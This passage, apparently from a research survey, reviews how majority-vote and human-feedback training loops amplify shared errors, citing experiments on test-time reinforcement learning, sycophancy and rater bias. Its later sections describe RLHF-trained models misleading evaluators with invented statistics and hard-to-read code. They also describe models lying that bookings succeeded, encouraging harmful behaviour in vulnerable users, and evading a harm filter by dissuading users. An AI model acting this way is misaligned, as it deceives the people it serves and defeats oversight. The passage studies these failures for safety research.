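People often choose among a model's outputs. Users of image generators, for example, may keep and share their favourite of several versions, and those pictures can end up in the training data of later models. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that repeated retraining on such choices maximises the expected reward, where the reward represents the preferences of the people choosing. If those preferences contain a shared error, the retraining optimises for the error too.

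A simple case shows how this happens. A chatbot gives two replies each time, the user picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. Let $p$ be the share of flattering replies, and let $q$ be the chance that a user prefers a flattering reply to a plain one. A flattering reply wins if both are flattering, or if only one is and the user prefers it:

$$p_{\text{next}} = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,q = p + p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

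If $q$ is even slightly above one half, $p$ rises every round until the model almost always flatters. With $q = 55\%$, $p$ rises from 50% to 90% in about 22 rounds.

Now mix in outside data in which half of the replies are flattering. The loop settles at these values:

| Outside data | Final share of flattering replies |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 52% |

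Without selection, even 1% outside data would eventually bring the share back to 50%. When users select, their preference moves the share away from that of the outside data in every round, so the final share depends on how much outside data is mixed in. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the loop can be stable with a positive fraction of real data, but the table shows that a stable loop can remain far from the outside data.

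*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a reply to their work, examines what happens when some of the choices are malicious. In experiments with an image generator, adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, drop the assumption that users' preferences stay fixed. When people come to prefer what they often see, and training relies entirely on their choices, the loop ends with a single output that had an early advantage. Which output remains depends on the starting point, much as in the majority-vote loop. With a large enough share of reference data, the loop instead ends in the same place from every starting point.

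In the chatbot example, suppose $q = 0.5 + 0.4\,(p - 0.5)$, so that users prefer flattery 70% of the time when they see nothing else and 30% of the time when they never see it. With 10% outside data, half of it flattering, the share of flattering replies settles at either 83% or 17%, depending on which kind of reply was more common at the start. The change occurs at an outside share of one sixth, above which the only end point is 50%.

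The outside data therefore determine whether the starting point matters and where the loop ends. Wei and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses the content and share of the reference data together, to preserve chosen attributes with as little of that data as possible. The developer still has to decide which attributes to preserve, and reference data containing the raters' errors would lead the loop back towards those errors.

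## Experiments with majority-vote labels where the right answer is known

To compare this theory with practice, researchers need a training loop in which they can check every aggregate. Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, is such a loop. It trains a language model on questions without using their answers:

1. The model answers a question many times, typically 32 or 64.
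2. A program reads the final answer in each response and finds the most common one.
3. Responses that give this answer earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.
4. The training algorithm updates the model, and the changed model casts the votes next time.

The votes are samples from a single model, so they share its systematic errors and change whenever the model does. The update is computed the same way with human votes, but the pattern of mistakes and the risk of collapse may differ.

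Most of these experiments use mathematics problems with an answer key that the researchers keep out of training. They can then count how many majority votes are wrong, work out which update the correct labels would have produced, and check whether accuracy rose. Researchers can rarely do all three with human feedback.

### Gains over the untrained model

Wilson and colleagues collected results from studies that compared majority labels with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for Zuo and colleagues are averages over three sets of competition problems (AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500). The figures for Shafayat and colleagues (2025), from *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, are approximate readings from a chart of final MATH-500 results.

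| Study | Model | Untrained | Majority labels | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.5 | 51.0 | 49.1 |
| Zuo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.3 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.7 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Shafayat and colleagues | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 43.0 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43 | 78.5 | 78 |
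| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 52 | 71 | 86.5 |

Majority labels improved every model, and in five of the six cases they did about as well as reference answers. The comparison in the first two rows favors majority labels, because the models given them were trained on the test questions, while the models given reference answers were trained on other problems. Wilson and colleagues caution that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

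Part of the gain may come from clearer presentation. In their own experiment, the program could find a final answer in 67% of responses at the start and in 84% after eight steps of training with reference answers. Both kinds of training give a response a reward of 0 if the program can't find a final answer in it, so the model can learn to state its answers clearly even when the majority answer is wrong.

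A stricter test is whether the trained model's single responses beat a majority vote by the untrained model. If training only made the model converge on its initial majority answer to each question, its single responses could never be more accurate than the initial vote. In the experiments of Zuo and colleagues, the untrained 7B model's vote was right on 66.4% of MATH-500, and the trained model's single responses were right more often than that.

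On harder problems, training doesn't show the same advantage over voting. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single responses after training and of a vote over 16 responses without training. Single responses were right 73.0% of the time on MATH-500, compared with 65.0% for the vote, but 48.9% compared with 49.4% on AMC and 15.8% compared with 19.2% on AIME 2024.

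### Runs that made the model worse

The paper by Shafayat and colleagues is also one of several that Wilson and colleagues cite for runs that improve a model and then collapse. Wang and colleagues tested five small models on six sets of questions. They reported each model's accuracy at the end of training rather than at its best point, since a developer without reference answers wouldn't know when to stop. Ordinary majority-vote training improved the model in 23 of the 30 combinations, left it worse than before in four, and collapsed in the other three.

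In one run that collapsed, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME25, a set of 30 hard competition problems. Its initial accuracy was 0.8%. Nearly all of its majority answers were wrong and stayed wrong, but the winning answer's share of the vote climbed towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. The two-answer recursion in the previous section predicts this outcome for a question whose initial majority answer is wrong.

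Agreement also rises during successful training, so its rise isn't a reliable warning sign. When Wilson and colleagues trained a model on reference answers, the average share of the leading answer rose from 38% to 55% over 26 steps. A better warning sign was the gap between how often responses matched the majority and how often they were right. It grew from 9 to 15 percentage points with majority labels but stayed at 9 or 10 with reference answers. However, a developer needs an answer key to measure this gap.

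Training on majority labels can also fail for models that start with some ability. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva, a set of physics-based mathematical problems. With majority labels, accuracy rose from 10.1% to a peak of 14.5% and then fell. A modified method, described below, brought the same model to 41.6%, so it was able to learn to solve more of the problems. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, Liao and colleagues found that majority labels lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%.

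### How often the majority is wrong

In Wilson and colleagues' main experiment, wrong majorities were more common on harder problems. The untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, gave a wrong majority answer to 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, or 49%. Its majority answers were correct on 74.7% of the whole benchmark, which implies that they were wrong on only about one in six of the less difficult problems.

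The same wrong label can produce very different numbers of wrong rewards. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 responses, of which 18 share a wrong answer, ten are right, and four give other wrong answers. The vote rewards the 18 and withholds the reward from the ten, so 28 of the 32 rewards are wrong. If instead the leading wrong answer has only six votes and the other 26 responses are all wrong in different ways, only six rewards are wrong, because the 26 correctly earn 0.

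Scattered mistakes of this kind can make the rewards look more reliable than the votes. In a run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, Shen and colleagues found that 94.7% of rewards were right in the first 15 updates and 94.2% in the last 15. Further training hadn't made the labels more accurate, and 82% of the reward errors in the last 15 updates were rewards for wrong responses.

A weak majority also has a stronger effect on each response that belongs to it. Many training algorithms divide the rewards' distances from the group average by their standard deviation. If a fraction $f$ of the responses earn the reward, Yan and colleagues show that each of them then gets a push of

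$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

The push per winning response is 0.88 when 18 of the 32 responses win and 2.08 when six do, although the total over all winners is somewhat smaller with six (12.5 against 15.9). A handful of responses can therefore pull the model quickly towards an answer that won by chance.

### Comparing the actual update with the correct one

Wilson and colleagues directly measured how much damage these wrong rewards do. For every response, they recorded the direction in which the parameters would move to make that response more likely. They could then calculate the update that any set of rewards would produce from the same responses, and compare updates by their cosine, which is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for updates in opposite directions.

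Even two correct updates differ if they come from different questions, because most of what a question contributes is specific to it. Across five models, the cosine between two such updates ranged from 0.37 to 0.84. To allow for this, the researchers split the questions into two halves and computed three cosines:

- $X$ compares the majority-vote update from one half with the correct update from the other.
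- $Y$ compares the correct updates from the two halves.
- $Z$ compares the majority-vote updates from the two halves.

The ratio $X/\sqrt{YZ}$ estimates what the cosine between the majority-vote and correct updates would be with unlimited questions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it is $0.834/\sqrt{0.842 \times 0.831}$, or about 0.997. For all five models, it is between 0.99 and 1.02 (values above 1 are estimation error), so on average the wrong votes barely changed the update's direction.

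This is surprising because the majority answer was right on only about a third of the 256 questions in the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. The main comparison uses the 164 questions that had both right and wrong responses, since the others contribute nothing to the correct update. When the researchers included all 256, the estimated cosine was still 0.985, but the misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 times the length of the correct update. Questions that the model never gets right therefore add a lot of noise with little common direction.

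#### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

Wilson and colleagues started from correct rewards and flipped some of them to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. They flipped rewards for randomly chosen responses in one version, and in the other they took rewards away from the longest correct responses and gave them to the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the estimated cosine between the resulting updates and the correct update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

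| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Flipping 20% of the labels at random doesn't change the update's direction, but flipping 20% based on length turns it about 73 degrees away from the correct direction. Flipping 30% based on length moves the model slightly backwards. The estimate of 1.036 is too noisy for a confidence interval. Larger batches wouldn't correct the length errors, because these errors share a direction.

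This experiment is more relevant to human feedback than the collapse on AIME25, because no model's votes determined the errors. Raters who reliably favoured short wrong answers over long right ones would produce the same rewards and therefore the same update. The experiment doesn't show how often real raters do this.

Errors that resemble one another don't always do this much harm. A publicly available reward model made errors even more alike than the length rule's, yet its estimated cosine was 0.982. According to the misdirection formula from the theory section, the damage depends on the errors' size as well as their alignment. A developer would therefore have to measure the update itself to know the damage, which requires reference answers.

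### How other questions repair a wrong majority

In the two Qwen3 models that Wilson and colleagues examined, each question in a batch of 64 to 128 caused less than 0.4% of the change in its own answers. The rest came from other questions, through the shared parameters.

In the first training batch, 76 of the questions with mixed responses had a wrong majority. To a first approximation, the update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them. This improvement came almost entirely from the other questions in the batch, which contributed 0.075 to the cosine between the update and the correct direction for a question with a wrong majority. With reference answers in place of majority votes, that contribution would have been 0.074.

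The same mechanism can correct answers to questions outside the training set. The previous section mentioned that 13 of 66 wrong majority answers became right, and these were on problems the model never trained on. Only three of the 68 right majority answers became wrong, fewer than one would expect from resampling alone.

But majority labels were worse than reference answers. The two runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order. The table gives their accuracy on MATH-500 before and after 20 steps.

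| | Before | Majority labels | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 64 responses | 0.747 | 0.772 | 0.845 |
| Gain for single responses | | 0.237 | 0.262 |
| Gain for the vote | | 0.026 | 0.099 |

Training on majority labels improved single-response accuracy by 90% as much as training on reference answers, but improved majority-vote accuracy by only about a quarter as much. The majority answer was correct on about 13 more problems after training on majority labels, compared with about 49 more after training on reference answers. Majority labels mostly made the model more consistent in giving the answers it already favoured, while reference answers also changed which answers it favoured.

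#### A small error that adds up

The majority-vote and reference-answer runs end up far apart, even though every update points almost the right way. Using more questions per batch didn't clearly narrow the gap. At step 10, on the hardest problems, a majority-vote run with 512 questions per batch had a vote accuracy of 0.545, compared with 0.582 for reference answers.

The small error shared by successive steps, described earlier, may explain part of the gap. Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.030 between the errors of different steps, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for the correct updates. Under the formula for adding vectors, a cosine of 0.03 means the shared part starts to dominate after about 33 steps, but the run lasted only 26. The measurements cover only nine steps, so they can't establish whether this accumulation explains the gap.

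The age of the labels also affected the update, even though old and current labels were almost equally accurate. At step 20, the researchers relabelled the current model's responses with the untrained model's majority answers. These old labels were right on 33% of questions and the current ones on 35%, but the update contained only 63% of the correct step with the old labels, compared with 98% with the current ones.

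### When each explanation applies

The explanation of collapse applies to each question separately, while the explanation of repair applies to the batch as a whole. They can both be right because there are important differences between the experiments behind them.

| | Collapse on AIME25 | Repair on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions available for training | 30 | about 29,000 |
| Visits to each question | up to 240 | at most one |
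| Right majorities at the start | almost none | about a third |
| Test questions | the same 30 | others |

In the repair experiment, the right labels taught general skills that also applied to questions with wrong labels. For that model, when a batch had more than about 37 questions, the common direction of the correct contributions outweighed their differences. AIME25 has only 30 questions, and almost none had a right majority answer, so there was little correct signal to build up. The model also trained on the same questions repeatedly, which gave each wrong answer many chances to reinforce itself.

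A small set of questions doesn't cause collapse by itself. On the same 30 problems, Wang and colleagues used majority labels to raise the accuracy of the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 6.1% to 17.4%. This model had started with more right answers to reinforce.

The final scores also suggest that models often end up always right or always wrong on individual questions, as the two-answer recursion predicts. Each score is the average accuracy over 32 responses to each of 30 problems, so almost any percentage was possible. Yet of the eight AIME runs that used majority labels and didn't collapse, five ended at 3.3%, 13.3%, 16.7% or 20.0%, the scores a model would get if it were always right on exactly 1, 4, 5 or 6 problems and always wrong on the rest. None of the untrained models had such a score.

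The two processes can also occur in the same run. After Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, it still solved about 90% of the problems that its initial vote had solved, lost the rest, and solved some new ones. The per-question account explains the settling and many of the losses, but the new solutions require information from other questions.

Sharing parameters does not always help, either. In Ding's theoretical work, discussed in the previous section, a tendency common to many questions can make them all converge on the same answer. The batch can therefore correct an error or spread it, depending on what the questions have in common.

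### Remedies that use only the votes

A developer without an answer key can still collect more votes, ignore weak majorities or give them less influence. The example with 18 wrong votes, 10 right ones and 4 others is a useful test of all three methods.

#### More votes

Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 votes per question on AMC. With more votes, both the labels and the model's accuracy fluctuated less during training. But extra votes reduce only sampling variation. If the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, more votes make that answer even more likely to become the label.

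Yan and colleagues found that doubling the votes from 32 to 64 raised the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 from 66.9% to 72.8%, though they also doubled the number of responses in each update, which may account for part of the gain. On Minerva, training broke down with 64 votes, as it had with 32, after accuracy peaked at only 10.8%.

#### Abstaining on weak majorities

Yan and colleagues propose a method that rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise no answer gets a positive label. The method also penalises answers that are both rare and uncertain. An answer counts as uncertain if the model's word-by-word probabilities were unusually spread out when it wrote the answer. Wrong answers are easier to recognise than right ones in this situation, and nearly all the negative labels were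 correct.

With 32 votes, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on AIME25 to 8.4%, against 2.6% for ordinary majority labels. Removing only the thresholds lowered accuracy to 3.9%, so abstaining accounted for much of the gain. But abstaining didn't work on its own, because a model that gets no reward on hard questions needs some other signal to learn from. Without the penalties for unlikely answers, accuracy fell to 1.2%, below that of ordinary voting.

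Abstaining can also discard too many labels. On Minerva, the same small model did worse with the new method (29.5%) than with ordinary voting (31.6%). Its answers varied widely, and differences in rounding and notation split the right answer into several candidates, so the thresholds often blocked useful labels.

In the test example, the wrong answer has 56% of the votes and leads by 25 points, so it passes both thresholds and receives the full label. Abstaining prevents errors only when the votes are visibly split, so it does not help when a confident majority is wrong.

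#### Reducing the influence of uncertain votes

Wang and colleagues keep every label but make the updates from weak majorities more cautious. They pair responses that match the chosen answer with responses that don't, and train the model to prefer the former. Let $\nu$ be the probability that the current model already assigns to such a preference. Each pair then gets a weight proportional to

$$\nu^{1/(2\kappa)}$$

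where $\kappa$ is the leading answer's share of the vote. Suppose one pair has $\nu = 0.6$ and another has $\nu = 0.4$. If the leading answer has 90% of the vote, they get 56% and 44% of the weight. If it has 25%, they get 69% and 31%. The weight shifts to pairs that the model already ranks as the label requires, and those change the parameters less.

The full method matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of 30 combinations. In two of those 24, both on AIME25, every method collapsed, including this one. Its clearest success was with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, where it raised accuracy from 39.5% to 45.3% while ordinary majority labels lowered it to 10.9%.

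Reweighting probably accounts for only part of the improvement. The full method also chooses the winning answer by how much recent training has raised the probability of the responses behind it, and it replays old answers on which all responses once agreed. With reweighting and a plain vote, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 44.6% on AMC and 71.4% on MATH-500, compared with 44.8% and 70.9% under ordinary majority-vote training. By design, reweighting also lets an answer with a large share of the vote keep nearly its full influence, even if it is wrong.

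### Remedies that check the answers

In the test example, only outside information can justify reversing the vote. That information can come from a tool that tests the responses or from a modest number of questions with known answers.

#### Checking by an external tool

Liao and colleagues use a second language model to turn each response into a short Python program that recomputes the answer. If the program's output matches the response's answer, that response gets five votes instead of one. Suppose this check confirms five of the ten right responses and wrongly confirms two of the 18 wrong ones. The right answer then wins with $5 \times 5 + 5 = 30$ votes to $2 \times 5 + 16 = 26$, even though fewer responses gave it.

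This method beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and test set. On MATH-500 it added 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the gain on AIME 2024 was larger, from 15.8% to 20.8%, although 5 points on a 30-problem test is 1.5 problems. Checking without running the code reached 18.3%, so the second model's assessment and the program's output both helped.

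The improvement was much bigger on the logic puzzles, where the second model translated each solution into logical constraints and an exact solver tested them. The solver can reject a wrong answer no matter how many voters support it. Accuracy reached 78.5%, compared with 52.1% before training and 48.6% with ordinary majority labels.

Even so, the check is reliable only if the translation is accurate. The checking model for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B judged only 73% of responses correctly, so confirmed responses get extra votes but the others still count. Counting only confirmed responses was less reliable. With a very small checking model, average accuracy on the three test sets was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% without any check. That model often wrote a program that just printed the answer copied from the response, so the program confirmed the answer whether or not it was right.

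Developers could test human votes the same way wherever a program can check the result, as with code or arithmetic, but there is no equivalent test for tone or helpfulness.

#### Learning to correct rewards

Shen and colleagues train a checking model on a separate set of questions with known answers. They give extra weight to popular wrong answers and unpopular right ones, the two cases that a vote gets wrong. They then freeze the checker and use it while another model trains on questions without known answers. They run the checker on the leading answer first, then on the runner-up if it rejects the leading one. If it rejects both, no response earns a reward. In the test example, the checker could reject the 18 and reward the ten.

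Training on the labelled questions cut the share of wrong answers that the checker accepted from 52% to 18%, measured on responses from ordinary majority-vote training. The researchers also applied both reward rules to the same 92,160 responses. The vote produced 5,100 wrong rewards and the checker 3,365. The checker rewarded 73% fewer wrong responses than the vote did, but it left more right responses unrewarded.

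Corrected rewards led to higher accuracy than ordinary majority labels in all nine configurations tested. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, the correction closed 68% of the accuracy gap between training with majority labels and training with reference answers. For Qwen3-1.7B on AMC, it closed 39%. The MATH-500 experiments used 130 questions to develop the checker and the other 370 for training without answers.

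The labelled questions can come from a different source than the new ones. A checker trained only on MATH problems raised the share of correct rewards from 61% to 89% when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on AMC. But if the checker keeps rejecting both leading answers to a question, every response gets a reward of 0, so the question adds nothing to the update and the model may continue to answer it wrongly.

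## Experiments with human evaluators and simulated users

The experiments on mathematics problems showed that wrong rewards can do far more harm when they are systematic than when they are random, so it matters which kind of mistake people make. Researchers have looked for systematic mistakes in existing preference data and tested whether models learn to exploit them during training.

### What raters reward

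Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two responses. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a formula to predict the raters' choices from those features. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices in a held-out set. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

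Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. Raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Even so, with $\tau = 0.1$, a 56–44 preference for agreement would raise the rate at which a model endorses users' mistakes from 10% to 55%, if nothing else about the responses affected the reward.

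When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a second version of the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored. Choosing the best of many responses with this version gave more truthful results than choosing with the original. When people chose between a correction and a well-written response that confirmed the user's mistake, they tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably.

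The regression can't show how much of the raters' preference for agreement is error. Many of the users' beliefs were presumably true, and raters are right to prefer a response that matches a true belief. The features also come from GPT-4's reading of the responses, not from an answer key.

There is some evidence that people share other preferences. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive or long. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model on a reward learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and the model's answers became longer and worse. A preference for length can affect answers on every topic.

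More recently, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of public models from five families to find when in training the sycophancy appears, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Models trained only to predict text seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected. Every version with later training did so to some degree, and if the user named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This fits the idea that raters are responsible but doesn't prove it, because later training usually includes imitation of example conversations as well as preference ratings. Yao and colleagues also identify a second form of sycophancy with a different origin.

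*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that they don't evaluate how people perceive it. A test that counts how often a model changes its answer can't show whether users would notice or mind the change.

### Raters under strain

Raters may also share errors because they share working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that prolonged stress may change which responses raters prefer, for example by leading them to favor ones that offer emotional validation sooner.

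Their model gives each judgement a hidden rater state. The aggregate then reflects the average over all the states in which people worked. Suppose that rested raters prefer a reassuring reply to an accurate one 45% of the time, strained raters prefer it 65% of the time, and 30% of judgements come from strained raters. Overall, the reassuring reply wins

$$0.7 \times 45\% + 0.3 \times 65\% = 51\%$$

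of comparisons, so the strain has reversed the majority. This happens even if each rater's state is independent of everyone else's. Hiring more raters from the same pool only measures the 51% more precisely. If a whole team is strained at the same time, a quality check based on agreement between raters won't notice anything wrong.

The numbers are invented because the paper contains no new data on raters. It offers a hypothesis, five testable predictions and a plan for an audit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with much less about people who rank responses. The two jobs may overlap, since the same contractors may employ workers for both. Checking the hypothesis directly would require records of workload, breaks and earlier assignments, which public datasets usually lack. Part of the audit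 instead looks for emotional language in finished models, but that language could have many causes, and the researchers don't claim to infer how any particular model was trained.

### A test with real evaluators

A weakness that evaluators share is more serious if training produces responses that exploit it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks that have reference answers.

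In the reading task, a model answers a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argues for its answer. The researchers recruited 35 freelancers through Upwork as evaluators and gave them three minutes to decide which option was right, with access to the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF.

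The training rewards came from cheaper substitutes for these evaluators. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a more general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' responses. For programming, programs earned the reward if they passed the benchmark's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write simple tests.

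RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows how the evaluators' verdicts changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
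| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators do worse than a coin toss. Under Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote of such evaluators becomes less accurate as the group grows. If every question were equally misleading and evaluators erred independently, one evaluator would be right 41.5% of the time and a majority vote of 11 only about 28% of the time.

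Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people. It wasn't due to less effort either, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. When the researchers trained with the reference answers as the reward, accuracy improved, and the model's remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

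The responses show why evaluators missed the trained models' errors. On the reading task, the arguments contained invented statistics and selective quotations, and they no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests instead of following the logic. Wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the corresponding program from before training.

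This study has the best human data on the question, but it measured only one stage of training against a fixed reward. The model was never trained on the 45 evaluators' verdicts, so the study can't show whether further rounds would have made the problem worse or given people time to notice it. The study also didn't vary the time limits or compare evaluators of different ability.

### The dispute over the training setup

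There is a more serious objection, and it concerns the training rather than the evaluators. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment and ended up publishing a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

They noticed that the trained reading model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They found the cause in the code, which cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's assessment, this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models were given no passage at all. Since neither the reading model nor the reward models could tell which option was right, training could only make the arguments more convincing.

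Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

In another run, which used the new model but the old shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy, but the change of model or the added reasoning stopped the decline without them. This is hard to reconcile with the critics' claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original result.

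A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The second point is reasonable, because raters often judge claims they can't verify. But it doesn't explain why the model had to answer without the passage, which a developer would normally try to avoid.

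The critics didn't repeat the human study, so its central finding that people approved many more wrong answers from these trained models still stands. They also tested only one of the three setups. On the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, though they would be surprised if this error explained most of the effect on that task. The study no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect by default. It is better evidence about the narrower case where whoever supplies the reward can't check the answer. In that case, every judgement lacks the same information, so collecting more judgements won't supply it.

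### Users who can be manipulated

Paid raters usually judge conversations between a model and somebody else, so the model has no information about them and can exploit only weaknesses common among raters. Users who rate their own conversations reveal a good deal about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what a model can learn from that information. Carroll is also one of the critics of the Wen study.

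They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, in repeated rounds. Each round, the current model talked to simulated users, the users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, and training made the approved responses more likely. Other language models played the users. There were four kinds of conversation:

- Users described a temptation, such as drug use, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. The model learned to encourage them.
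- Users asked for a booking, and the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree with even extreme ones.

These changes appeared within a few rounds, although they often went against the model's safety training. Even before the experiments, the model tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave bad advice about first-time risks. Every user in this first set of experiments rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, particularly for the therapy conversations.

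The researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most rewarded sound advice, and as few as 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Background descriptions portrayed the first group as independent and the second as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and treated the rest appropriately. The result held even when the descriptions didn't explicitly call these users gullible.

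A 98% majority of good raters failed to protect the 2% of users who were vulnerable because each user rated only the replies they received, so the majority could not outvote the vulnerable users. As long as some cue in the text distinguishes the two groups, training can produce replies that each group rates highly. The covariance account of sycophancy is consistent with this, since it applies to each prompt separately. The pattern is also hard to spot by sampling, since a developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

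#### Safeguards

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data into every training round. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of the total, the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations didn't fall by much. The models did score better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on those tests. The tests were weak detectors anyway. They often showed no change after training on manipulable users, and when only 2% of users were manipulable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

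The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training, regardless of the user's feedback. The researchers tried four versions, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, it removed much of the openly harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. The filter backfired in the booking conversations, where the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed this behaviour more often than it missed the lies, and a human reader might miss it too.

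These experiments used simulated people whose weaknesses the researchers had written into the instructions. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the researchers call the scenario about first-time risks unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. The experiments establish that this kind of training can find a small group of exploitable users, but they don't show how many real users would reward such treatment. Repeating the study with real people would be expensive and, for the therapy conversations, hard to justify ethically. The best real-world evidence comes from products, including the withdrawn ChatGPT update.

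### Several unreliable trainers

Other experiments test how much error a learner can tolerate when several trainers give feedback. The results are more encouraging, partly because of how the researchers simulate mistakes.

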